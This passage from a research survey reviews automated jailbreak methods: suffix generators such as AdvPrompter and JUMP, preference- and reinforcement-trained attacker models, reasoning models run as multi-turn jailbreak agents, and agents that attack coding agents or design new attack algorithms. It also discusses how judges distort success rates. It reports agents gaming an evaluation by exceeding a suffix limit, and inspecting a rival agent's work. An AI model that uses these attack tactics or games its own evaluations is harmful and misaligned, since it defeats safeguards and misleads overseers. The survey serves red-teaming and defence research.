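Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten attempts with the plain version succeeded on about 8% of the 104 requests, and a single attempt on about 1%. Paulus and colleagues then tried a warm start. They used their search to find good suffixes against Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned AdvPrompter on those, and only then trained it against Llama-2. This raised the success rate to 46.1% with ten attempts and 12.5% with one, but the suffixes became less fluent, with a perplexity of 159 compared with 87 for the plain version. On Vicuna-7B, the warm start made little difference. It probably helped more on Llama-2 because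 the search can only choose among tokens that AdvPrompter proposes. An untrained AdvPrompter rarely proposes tokens that make a resistant target more likely to comply, so it has little to learn from.

The Llama-2 comparison is weak evidence that AdvPrompter outperforms GCG on resistant targets. Zou and colleagues reported that a single GCG suffix succeeded on 84% of new requests to the same model, but the figure here is 1%, so the two setups can't have been equivalent. The evidence for the warm start's effect is stronger, because both versions of AdvPrompter were tested the same way.

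AdvPrompter also trades some reliability for speed. Against Vicuna-7B, GCG's suffixes worked on 99.1% of the training requests when it searched separately for each one. With one suffix per request, AdvPrompter succeeded on 56.7% of the same requests, although it had trained on them.

Some of the successes were false positives. In one case, the suffix turned a request for help with bullying into a request for material to help people recognise it, and the keyword rule counted the harmless answer as a jailbreak. Under StrongREJECT, a stricter judge that uses GPT-4, AdvPrompter's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell to 72.8% with ten attempts and 22.7% with one.

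Hsu, Su and Chen (2025), in *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, independently reproduced the main pattern, in which AdvPrompter succeeds much more often on Vicuna than on Llama-2. Using the same split of the requests, they got success rates of 82.7% and 36.5% on Vicuna-7B and 7.7% and 2.9% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### What ten attempts add

AdvPrompter samples its tokens partly at random, so it can write ten different suffixes for a request in little more time than one, while GCG would have to repeat its whole search for each. ASR@10, the share of requests for which at least one of ten suffixes works, is therefore a natural measure for AdvPrompter. Comparing it with ASR@1 shows roughly whether the successes are spread across many requests or concentrated in a few.

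Suppose that every attempt on Vicuna-7B had an independent 33.4% chance of success, whatever the request. The share of requests with at least one success in ten attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.334)^{10}\approx 0.983$$

If each attempt independently had a 33.4% chance of success, only about two of the 104 requests would fail on all ten attempts. The measured ASR@10 was 87.5%, which means 13 requests failed on all ten, so success must be concentrated on some requests. The figures would nearly fit a set in which one request in eight never works and each of the others has a 38% chance per attempt, which gives an ASR@1 of 33.4% and an ASR@10 of about 87%. The real success rates surely vary more between requests. The concentration was even stronger on Llama-2. For the warm-started version, independent attempts with a 12.5% chance of success would give an ASR@10 of about 74%, but the measured figure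 was 46.1%.

This may be because the target refuses some requests however the suffix reads, or because AdvPrompter writes much the same suffix each time for a given request, so that its attempts succeed or fail together. The target ran at temperature 0 in these tests, so all the variation had to come from AdvPrompter. The success rates are consistent with both explanations. Extra attempts help less and less, and Paulus and colleagues found that the success rate levelled off at around ten attempts.

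Even without training to write adversarial suffixes, the original Llama-2-7B jailbroke Vicuna-7B on more requests as the number of attempts rose. Some of AdvPrompter's ASR@10 therefore comes from having ten varied tries at a weak target. ASR@1 better measures what it learned from training.

### Transfer to closed models

Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13B and tested its suffixes on the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With one attempt per request, AdvPrompter succeeded more often than the alternatives on both models, and its lead grew with ten attempts. They attribute this to AdvPrompter fitting its suffixes to each request. A universal suffix is the same for every request, so if the closed model resists it, the attacker needs another long search to find a new one.

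In Hsu and colleagues' results, transfer depended heavily on the model used in training. With ten attempts and Llama Guard as judge, an AdvPrompter trained against Llama-3-8B succeeded on 85.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 14.4% to GPT-4 and 24.0% to GPT-4o. One trained against Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 32.7% of requests to GPT-3.5, 1.9% to GPT-4 and 86.5% to GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is odd because the same AdvPrompter had little success against Llama-2-7B-Chat itself, and it may be an accident of one training run. Success against the model used in training was a poor predictor of success against other models.

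### Training the target on the generated prompts

Defenders can also use a fast generator of attacks. Paulus and colleagues used AdvPrompter to write 2,000 prompts for each of two targets, paired every prompt with a refusal, and fine-tuned the target on the pairs. They then attacked it again on requests outside the training set. ASR@6 fell from 81.8% to 3.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 93.3% to 1.9% on Mistral-7B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.3 points.

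This first result overstates the strength of the defence, because the target had just been trained to refuse prompts from the same attacker model. The researchers then ran a fairer test by training AdvPrompter again, this time against the fine-tuned target. Its success rate was about a third of what it had been against the original target. Fine-tuning therefore made the target harder to attack, but retraining the attacker restored much of the success that the first test seemed to have eliminated. MMLU also doesn't measure whether the target has started to refuse harmless requests that resemble the attacks, which is a natural side effect of this kind of training.

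Paulus and colleagues suggest training the attacker and target against each other in repeated cycles, but they ran only one cycle. They claimed state-of-the-art results in the 2024 abstract. After adding a second set of requests for the 2025 conference version, they instead called the results "highly competitive" (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025).

### A fixed set of suffixes

*ProAdvPrompter* (Di et al., 2025) overcame the earlier weakness on Llama-2. It reports success on 99.68% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and 97.12% to Llama-3-8B after ten attempts, about double the rates of earlier work. The method trains the attacker model in two stages and adds a new prompt template and a filtering mechanism. As the Vicuna calculation shows, a success rate after ten attempts doesn't measure how often a single suffix works.

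Hsu and colleagues asked whether the attacker model needs any training at all. Their method, JUMP, keeps its weights fixed and uses it only to propose tokens, while a search builds a small set $Q$ of suffixes that between them cover many requests:

$$\min_{Q}\sum_{(x,y)}\min_{q\in Q}\mathcal{L}(x,q,y)$$

The inner minimum means only the best suffix in the set counts for each request. Using a set is a compromise between one universal suffix, which did worse in the paper's tests, and a new suffix for every request.

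Without any readability constraint, JUMP outperformed AdvPrompter on most target models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it reached 48.1% with ten attempts and 27.9% with one. The single-attempt figures are hard to compare because JUMP ranks its suffixes by their loss on the target response for each request and tries the best one first, while AdvPrompter's first attempt is a random draw.

However, JUMP's prompts were less readable than AdvPrompter's, with a perplexity of 977 on Llama-2 compared with 160. When Hsu and colleagues made the search favour fluent candidates, ASR@10 fell by more than ten percentage points on both Llama models. They recovered the loss only by starting the search from human-written templates. The method then reached 55.8% on Llama-2 at a perplexity of 119, and 82.7% on Llama-3-8B at a perplexity of 82.

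The starting template mattered even more for transfer. Hsu and colleagues developed two sets of prompts against Llama-3-8B, one starting from their own templates and the other from a template used by an earlier method, also called AutoDAN, that evolves human-written prompts. With ten attempts, the first set succeeded on 8.7% of requests to GPT-4 and 15.4% to GPT-4o, while the second succeeded on 51.9% and 82.7%. The template doesn't fully explain the difference, because AutoDAN's own search, starting from its usual template, reached only 9.6% and 20.2%. Combining the AutoDAN template with Hsu and colleagues' search worked far better than the separate results would suggest. Because they started from human-written text, the best prompts in the study were only partly machine-written.

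### Learning from preferences

AdvPrompter and JUMP need the target's output probabilities during development. *JailPO* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only the target's text output for training. It uses two attacker models built from Llama-2-7B. One rewrites a harmful question in more roundabout language, and the other writes templates that surround the question with a scenario.

Training has two stages. First, each attacker model learns to imitate examples, most of which GPT-3.5 produced by elaborating on existing questions and 78 human-written templates. Next, it writes ten candidates for each input, and the researchers try these on Llama-2. A classifier decides which candidates work, and the results become pairs of a better prompt $w$ and a worse one $l$. The second stage minimises

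$$-\log\sigma\big(r(w)-r(l)-\beta\big)$$

where $r$ is proportional to the average log-probability per token that the attacker model assigns to a prompt, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a margin. The loss falls as the attacker model makes the better prompt more probable relative to the worse one. Developers use the same technique to teach chatbots which answers people prefer.

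With one prompt per request, the trained template writer did better than the human-written templates it had learned from on the two more resistant targets. It succeeded on 6.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 15.2% to GPT-3.5, while the human-written templates averaged 1.9% and 9.5%. Training made almost no difference on Mistral-7B (55.6% against 55.2%) or Vicuna-7B (24.6% against 26.5%). Li and colleagues noticed that Vicuna sometimes failed to follow the more complicated templates and gave irrelevant answers.

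In an ablation averaged over three open targets, training the attacker models to imitate GPT-3.5's rewrites raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points over the bare questions. Preference training with feedback from the target, the method's main novelty, added only about two more.

A third version of the attack sends the rewritten question first and adds a template only if the target refuses. Over three rounds, it succeeded at least once on 36.2% of requests to GPT-3.5, more than any other method in the comparison. But it could send up to two prompts per round, or six in total, while methods that send one prompt per round had only three.

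The prompts worked on the other targets even though the feedback came only from Llama-2. Feedback from Vicuna or Mistral instead produced templates that did significantly worse on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues suspect that feedback from a well-defended model produces better prompts, because prompts that get past it have to be good. Hsu and colleagues' experience with AdvPrompter suggests a limit to this. Training against Llama-2 gave worse transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than training against Llama-3, perhaps because the plain AdvPrompter rarely succeeded on Llama-2 and so had few successes to learn from.

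### Reinforcement learning, second attempt

Reinforcement learning can train an attacker model using a successful jailbreak directly as the reward. Paulus and colleagues tried this before settling on their alternating method. It found a working suffix when they trained on a single request, but it failed to learn anything useful from the full set of requests. They say this was probably because the attacker model had about 32,000 possible tokens to choose from at every step, and because so few suffixes worked that it seldom received a clear signal.

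By 2026 other groups had made it work. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had already had safety training, to write attacks. They described each goal in plain language, and a much larger model turned the description into specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a checklist for judging the reply. Qwen3-8B received the goal with an example or a disguise and wrote a complete prompt instead of a suffix. The reward was low for output in the wrong format, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that failed, and high for one that succeeded.

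This setup probably avoids the shortage of rewards that made the earlier attempt fail. Padmakumar and colleagues mention that Qwen3-8B could already write some effective attacks from the detailed instructions alone, so training had successes to reinforce from the start. The trained versions consistently outperformed the original model.

They also did better on goals that were absent from training, including types of misbehaviour that ordinary safety classifiers cover poorly. The researchers judged success with detectors that were not used in the reward. This test is stricter than AdvPrompter's, which drew its new requests from the same collection as its training requests. An attacker model that had only learned to score well with its training judge would probably have failed the stricter test.

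Getting varied attacks is harder, because a reward for success alone does not train the attacker model to find a second method once it has found one. This is how Perez and colleagues ended up with so many questions about invisibility. Padmakumar and colleagues' reward has no term for variety either. They rely on a training set of 36,220 varied instructions, so that the attacker model at least receives different requests.

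*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) rewards the attacker model for variety. In an initial stage, a classifier checks whether each prompt still matches the original request, and prompts that pass earn more the more they differ from the others in their group. Without this check, the model could easily produce variety by going off topic. The paper argues that strictly rewarding success at this early stage tends to trap training in a local optimum, where small changes no longer help and the model keeps repeating similar prompts.

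The most detailed evidence on transfer comes from *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which trains attacker models to hold conversations over several turns. Training against more resistant targets improved transfer, as Li and colleagues had suggested, but the attacker models still specialised. One trained against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, did well on Qwen2.5-7B but less well on Llama-3.1-8B.

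An attacker model trained against gpt-oss and Llama together averaged 85.85% on those two families and 89.60% on Qwen, which it had not trained against. The Qwen figure was the highest average that any attacker model reached outside its own training, but these averages cover different targets, and this one covers only Qwen. Attacks would normally do worse on an unfamiliar model, so the higher average on Qwen suggests that Qwen models are easier to jailbreak, which may explain some of the lead.

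## Reasoning models and agents that plan attacks on their own

In PAIR, TAP and AdvPrompter, people designed the procedure and the attacker model supplied the wording. A reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, can also do part of the planning. Given a goal and a limited number of turns, it can choose how to open a conversation, when to ask for more and how to respond to a refusal. An agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, can research attacks by writing an attack program, testing it and revising it.

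### Conversations planned by the attacker model

A multi-turn attack spreads the request over several messages, and the target receives the whole conversation so far, whereas in PAIR it receives only the latest prompt. *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes several automated multi-turn attacks. Crescendo begins with harmless conversation and gradually steers it towards the request, Foot-In-The-Door builds on small concessions, and X-Teaming divides the planning, writing and revising among several models.

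Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tried a much simpler arrangement. They gave a reasoning model one set of instructions containing the harmful request, then let it talk to the target for ten turns without further help. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each tried 70 requests, in seven categories such as cybercrime and drugs, on each of nine targets. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 rated all 25,200 replies from 0 to 5, and were told to give a 5 only to detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the success rates are for an earlier generation.

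The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any target gave any attacker even one reply that got the top score. With four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, each request had 360 chances to succeed. The figure therefore estimates how often someone who tried every attacker on every target would get at least one harmful answer. It is a poor estimate of how often a particular attacker jailbreaks a particular target.

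The results for individual models are more informative. The confidence intervals in the table come from an earlier preprint of the same title (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025).

| Model | Role | Requests with a top score (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 90.0 | 80.8–95.1 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 87.1 | 77.3–93.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 71.4 | 60.0–80.7 |
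| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 12.9 | 6.9–22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 90.0 | 80.8–95.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 71.4 | 59.9–80.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | Target | 71.4 | 59.9–80.7 |
| GPT-4o | Target | 61.4 | 49.7–72.0 |
| o4-mini | Target | 34.3 | 24.3–46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 32.9 | 23.0–44.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2.9 | 0.8–9.8 |

These figures are still based on the best of several tries. A request counts toward an attacker's figure if the attack worked on any of the nine targets, and toward a target's figure if any of the four attackers succeeded. Even so, the four attackers between them got a top-scoring answer from Claude 4 Sonnet on only two of the 70 requests.

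As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues put each request directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring answers, on three of the 70 requests (4.28%). The conversations clearly made a large difference, but the comparison exaggerates it somewhat because a target had one chance to answer each direct request and 40 chances across the conversations.

The published scores are averages over the three judges, which implies that a reply got the top score only if all three gave it a 5. The judges were not independent of the models under test, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target and had written the requests. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves to check the ratings, and their averages agreed closely with the judges'.

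### Why attackers stopped or failed

DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped pursuing the goal once it had a harmful answer. Sometimes it identified the exchange as a jailbreak and withdrew, citing ethical or safety concerns. At other times it began summarising the target's replies instead of requesting more. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target after the first harmful answer and make no further requests. Grok 3 Mini kept requesting more detail and had the highest average harm score of the four models over all turns, at 2.19 compared with 1.85 for DeepSeek-R1.

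Stopping early doesn't matter to someone who needs only one answer, but it affects comparisons between attackers. Grok 3 Mini leads when scores are averaged over all ten turns, which favours persistent attackers. DeepSeek-R1 leads on the number of requests with at least one top score, which does not favour them.

Qwen3 235B failed for different reasons. It often announced the questions it was going to ask or explained its strategy to the target, despite instructions to keep the strategy hidden. It also confused its role and began trying to prevent a jailbreak. Targets refused 2,003 of its 6,300 messages, or nearly a third, compared with 801 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that reasons at length can therefore still fail as an attacker for reasons other than a lack of persuasive skill.

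*SEMA-Auto* (2026) trains an attacker model to read each reply and decide whether to continue the conversation. In most multi-turn attacks, a fixed limit or a separate judge ends it. The decision was hard to train, and the paper describes a failure called decision collapse. It overcomes this with synthetic examples, followed by reinforcement learning that supervises the decision directly. The paper reports the highest ASR on a single attempt among the methods it compares, with close to the fewest turns.

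### How much of the plan was the model's own

Hagendorff and colleagues call their attackers autonomous because nobody intervened during the conversations, but the attackers' instructions suggested persuasive strategies, explained how to deal with refusals and described how a multi-turn attack works. When the researchers cut the instructions to a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker did not appear able to do so.

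The attackers' tactics also came largely from the instructions. About 85% of their messages used flattery or tried to build rapport, 69% claimed an educational or research purpose, and 66% described a hypothetical situation. Hagendorff and colleagues found that these tactics mostly matched the ones they had listed, with little additional creativity. The model chose how to word the tactics and when to use them, but the method is still more like PAIR than the word "autonomous" suggests, since PAIR's attacker model also receives suggested approaches and examples.

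A person still has to write the instructions, but only once. Hagendorff and colleagues refined theirs through extensive pretesting, then used them for every request and target. An attacker who obtained such instructions would need little skill to reuse them, which supports the paper's claim that reasoning models make jailbreaking accessible to non-experts.

The evidence that reasoning is necessary is weaker. The researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a model without a separate reasoning stage, and tested it on a random subset of the requests. Only four of 900 target replies got the top score, and the researchers concluded that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate. But DeepSeek-V3's average harm score was 0.885, higher than the 0.55 averaged by Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model. Reasoning was therefore not enough to ensure a high score, and a test of one non-reasoning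 model can't show that it is necessary. Models with and without reasoning may also differ in how well they follow long instructions.

Conversations of more than ten turns did not have higher success rates either, and every attacker except Grok 3 Mini reached its highest harm score before the tenth turn.

Researchers have seldom compared multi-turn attacks under the same conditions, so it is difficult to say which part of an attack matters most. *MT-JailBench* separates attacks into components and tests each one with everything else fixed. One experiment compares listing many distinct strategies with repeatedly sampling from a single strategy. The paper concludes that progress depends on how an attack searches the possible conversations as well as on how many strategies it has.

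### The capability gap between attacker and target

A stronger model might be both better at attacking and harder to attack. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and an attack based on Zeng and colleagues' persuasion techniques. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests, and each pair's score was the highest ASR among the four attacks.

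Safety-trained models usually refuse to write attacks, so Panfilov and colleagues first fine-tuned all 22 attacker models to stop them from refusing. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The highest success rate against a target fell as the target's score rose, and fell rapidly once the target outscored the strongest attacker.

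Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap between an attacker with score $a$ and a target with score $t$ as

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The logarithms stretch the scale near its ends, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. For each target they fitted a line relating the gap to the success rate on the same kind of scale:

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}} = k\delta + b$$

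The median line across targets has $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. For an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest in the study, this gives a success rate of about 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 9% against one that scores 80%. These are best-of-25 rates, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

A curve fitted to the relationship for Qwen2.5 targets also closely predicted success rates against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, all of which outscored every attacker. But the four earliest Llama models in the study were much harder to jailbreak than their scores would suggest, and the median line excludes them. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training. The Llama-2 models tend to refuse even harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B appears to have been trained on attacks. Later Llama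 models followed the general trend. Capability is therefore a useful predictor of resistance only when developers put similar effort into safety.

Scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, correlated more strongly with attack success than scores on the science and engineering parts did. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion and insight into other minds help an attacker. That would fit the heavy use of flattery and pretexts in the conversations Hagendorff and colleagues studied. But better models score higher on nearly everything, and a multiple-choice psychology test doesn't measure persuasiveness directly.

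When the researchers ran PAIR with two fixed attackers, changing the judge inside the attack loop barely affected the final success rate (ASR@25). A better judge helped only when the attacker could submit just one prompt, by improving the choice of which one. This is some evidence that Tan and colleagues' gains did not come mainly from their more informative judge, although their judge also changed the kind of feedback, and both attackers in this test were small.

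Multi-turn attacks had no general advantage. Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP with the same number of queries, but outperformed both on more robust targets. Panfilov and colleagues think Crescendo originally succeeded because of the strength of GPT-4, which its inventors used as the attacker.

They also use the median line to forecast how well human red-teamers will do against future models, treating a person as an attacker that scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The line gives a success rate of 31% against a target with the same score and about 11% against one that scores 95%. The direction of the forecast is more credible than the numbers, because no human took part in the experiment and the formula treats a person as a language model running one of four published attacks. People can reuse a trick that works on one request for all the others, which most of these attacks don't do. A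 small model trained specifically to attack, like those in the previous section, could also do better than its MMLU-Pro score predicts.

A deployed model can become easier to jailbreak even if it doesn't change, because each new open model gives attackers a stronger tool. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest existing systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

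### Attacker refusals in the statistics

Studies handle refusals by the attacker model differently, so their success rates apply to people with different levels of access to that model. Hagendorff and colleagues used the models as released and kept in their results the cases where the attacker model withdrew or became confused about its role. Their rates apply to someone who can use a commercial model but not retrain it. Panfilov and colleagues' rates apply to someone who can obtain an open model's weights and remove its refusals.

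*Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2025) excludes 1,316 of its 6,000 interactions between attackers and targets, or 22%, because the attacker model refused. Among the rest, the average harm rose with the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's, with a correlation of 0.51. This agrees in direction with Panfilov and colleagues' result, but the correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between pairs. Size is a cruder measure than a capability test, since a recent small model can outperform an older large one.

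The same paper found a rank correlation of −0.927 between the frequency of refusals and the average harm. Training models to refuse to write attacks therefore seems useful as a safeguard, and DeepSeek-R1's withdrawals show that it can work even partway through a conversation. But it protects only closed models. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from all 22 of their open models with a small amount of fine-tuning.

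### Agents that improve attack algorithms

In *Claudini* (2026), language model agents write search algorithms like GCG instead of writing the attacks themselves. These algorithms then search for the tokens that make up the attack.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Claude Code, a library of more than 30 published algorithms with their results. The agent reads the results so far, proposes a new algorithm and writes the code. A script runs the algorithm within a fixed limit on computation and returns the loss, which, like GCG's, measures how far the target model is from producing the desired output. The agent studies the result and tries again. Every version is added to the library, so later versions can build on it.

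The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack counted as successful if the model labelled a harmful message as safe. This would get the message past the filter, but the chatbot behind it might still refuse to answer. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

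The best published algorithm, an improved version of GCG, succeeded on 47.5% of the 40 requests. Two independent runs of the agent, with 100 versions each, produced algorithms that succeeded on 75% and 80%. The published algorithms had reached a lower loss on the development request but did much worse on the new ones, which suggests overfitting. For each run, the researchers report the version with the highest ASR on the test requests, which tends to overstate how well it works. The better run's lead of 13 requests out of 40 is probably too large for this to explain fully.

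Another experiment tested whether the algorithms would work on a different task. The agent had developed them by trying to force three small models to output randomly chosen tokens. The researchers then used them for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model is processing for someone else. They tried to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, output a particular word. The best algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning. This result is stronger evidence of a general improvement than that of the first experiment, because the agent had used neither the target model nor the task during development.

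The agents produced few new ideas and made most of their progress by combining parts of published algorithms and adjusting the settings. The best algorithm in the random-token experiment merged two earlier versions and then went through dozens of adjustments. The main novelties were ways to restart a stuck search. When the researchers supplied only GCG, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library, even though it had internet access and found another published method online. The agents were therefore extending human research, but they contributed more than a search for better settings, since automatic tuning of 25 published algorithms, with 100 trials for each, did not match their results.

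The loop can run without people, but people had to check its results because some of the apparent improvements were not real. Late in one run, Claude Opus 4.6 began to exploit the evaluation by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, trying many random starting points and beginning each search from the previous best answer. These tricks reduced the loss on the development request but did not help on the test requests. In a separate run, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that solved the random-token task without improving the algorithm, and the researchers told it to stop. In another run, it inspected a competing agent's work on the same machines and tried to build on it, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

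*Claudini*'s attacks need white-box access, and the paper says they are not a major leap in jailbreak strength. Its main recommendation is that defenders treat attacks developed by agents as the minimum test of any new defence.

*AutoRISE* (2026) applies a similar loop to readable jailbreaks. A coding agent edits a single program that generates jailbreak prompts. Fixed software runs the program against several targets, and three judges evaluate the replies. The agent keeps an edit if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. It also sees which techniques worked, how each target responded and the judges' reasons. Unlike GPTFuzzer, which mutates templates in a fixed set of ways, the agent can change any part of the program.

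### Agents that attack other agents

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used an agent to look for weaknesses in two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. These tools can change files and run commands, so a successful attack leads to a harmful action rather than a harmful answer. The coding agents ran on MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead of their usual Anthropic and OpenAI models, so the results don't show how either company's complete product would perform.

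The AHA system stores explanations of why attacks work instead of the attacks themselves. Before designing an attack, its researcher agent must commit to a hypothesis and specify what evidence would refute it. The agent then runs the attack in an isolated copy of the target, and another agent decides whether the record of the target's actions confirms the hypothesis, refutes it or is inconclusive. Committing to the hypothesis first prevents the researcher agent from inventing an explanation after a lucky success.

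An explanation has to pass a statistical threshold before AHA keeps it for later use. If $n$ tests gave a clear result and $c$ of them confirmed the explanation, it needs at least three confirmations, at least one successful attack, and

$$\frac{c+1}{n+2} \geq 0.6$$

Three confirmations in four tests give 4/6, or about 0.67, which is enough, but three in five give 4/7, or about 0.57, which is too low. The fraction adds one to the confirmations and two to the tests so that a short run of successes doesn't produce a score of 1.

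AHA kept 117 explanations. In the largest group, the target accepted claims of authorisation without checking them. In the next largest, the harm was split across steps that each looked routine but together removed a safeguard.

In the final test, AHA made one attempt at each new case, without feedback. The table shows the ASR averaged over the three models for AHA, the best of five other automated methods, and the attacks published with each benchmark.

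| Benchmark and agent | AHA (%) | Best other automated method (%) | Published attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard, Claude Code | 77.4 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| AgentHazard, Codex | 74.8 | 64.5 | 54.8 |
| AgentDyn, Claude Code | 25.0 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| AgentDyn, Codex | 20.2 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| DTap, Claude Code | 47.6 | 41.5 | 48.6 |
| DTap, Codex | 36.7 | 34.7 | 37.1 |

Overall, AHA averaged 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for *AutoRISE*, the best of the five other automated methods. The published attacks, which anyone could already copy, averaged 37.0%, so AHA's lead over them was about ten percentage points, compared with 14 over *AutoRISE*. On DTap, the published attacks did slightly better than AHA. The type of task mattered more than the method. Every method did far worse on AgentDyn, which hides the attack in outside material that the agent reads, than on AgentHazard, which uses direct messages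 from a malicious user.

Part of AHA's lead comes from a stronger attacker model. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the other methods generated their attacks during development with Qwen-3.7-Max. Mao and colleagues reran AHA with Qwen-3.7-Max against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code and compared it with four of the five other methods. AHA tied the best of them on AgentHazard at 70.0% and led by about one percentage point on DTap. It was clearly ahead only on AgentDyn, with 33.9% compared with 23.2%. AHA had scored higher on all three benchmarks with the stronger model, which is consistent with Panfilov and colleagues' results.

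Requiring a refutable hypothesis seemed to help, since removing the requirement lowered the success rate by an average of 13.4 percentage points. Mao and colleagues also removed the agent that periodically reviews the collected explanations. In one setting, this lowered the success rate during development only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new cases by 17.8 points. An attack's success during development can therefore be a poor predictor of how well it will work later.

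AHA also made fewer attempts on the targets than any other automated method, with 594 in total for Claude Code compared with at least 826 for each of the others. These counts exclude the computation that the researcher agent and its assistants used for planning, so they don't show that AHA used less computation overall.

The explanations transferred fairly well between models. On AgentHazard, explanations developed against one model and used on another succeeded on average 88% as often as those developed against the target itself. Explanations from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the easiest of the three models to attack, transferred best. This differs from Li and colleagues' finding that feedback from a well-defended target produces better attacks, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. The explanations transferred less dependably between kinds of task. Those from DTap reached a success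 rate of 53.7% on AgentHazard but only 7.7% on AgentDyn.

Each explanation includes the condition that makes an attack possible, so it also suggests a repair, such as checking authorisation before a privileged action. Mao and colleagues wrote one repair for each type of weakness on AgentHazard. Together the repairs lowered the success rate by 41.1 percentage points, to 36.7% for Claude Code and 33.3% for Codex. However, the test only replayed existing attacks, and AHA did not develop new ones against the repaired agents. When Paulus and colleagues let AdvPrompter develop new attacks against a fine-tuned target, it recovered much of its success.

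## How judges and test protocols change the measured success rate

The judge, the number of attempts and the choice of requests can each change the measured success rate by tens of percentage points. Chao and colleagues measured a success rate of 48% for PAIR against GPT-4, while Mehrotra and colleagues measured 60%. The two teams used different judges, requests and attacker models, so the gap doesn't show that either ran the attack better.

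### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is the keyword rule, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A reply that opens with a disclaimer containing such a phrase and then complies is counted as a refusal. Gibberish, off-topic replies, and enthusiastic replies with no useful content are counted as successes if they contain no refusal phrase.

A trained classifier, which is a model fine-tuned on labelled replies, is fast and gives the same verdict each time, but it can fail on replies unlike those in its training data. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such classifier flagged replies containing only special tokens, and its developers had to filter those replies out.

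A language model can also judge replies against a written rubric. It can assess whether a reply answers the request, but a cooperative tone can mislead it, as Soosahabi and Namsani's decoys misled PAIR's judge.

The other three are usually checked against human judgement, but human annotators also need a definition of success. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted a reply as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. A stricter definition would require useful content, which is harder to check because the annotator may need expert knowledge.

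### StrongREJECT

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a rubric that scores the quality of an answer as well as compliance. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

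A compliant reply rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets rescaled ratings of 0.25 and 0.75, and a score of 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant reply with the lowest rating on both scales. A keyword rule would count both compliant replies as full successes.

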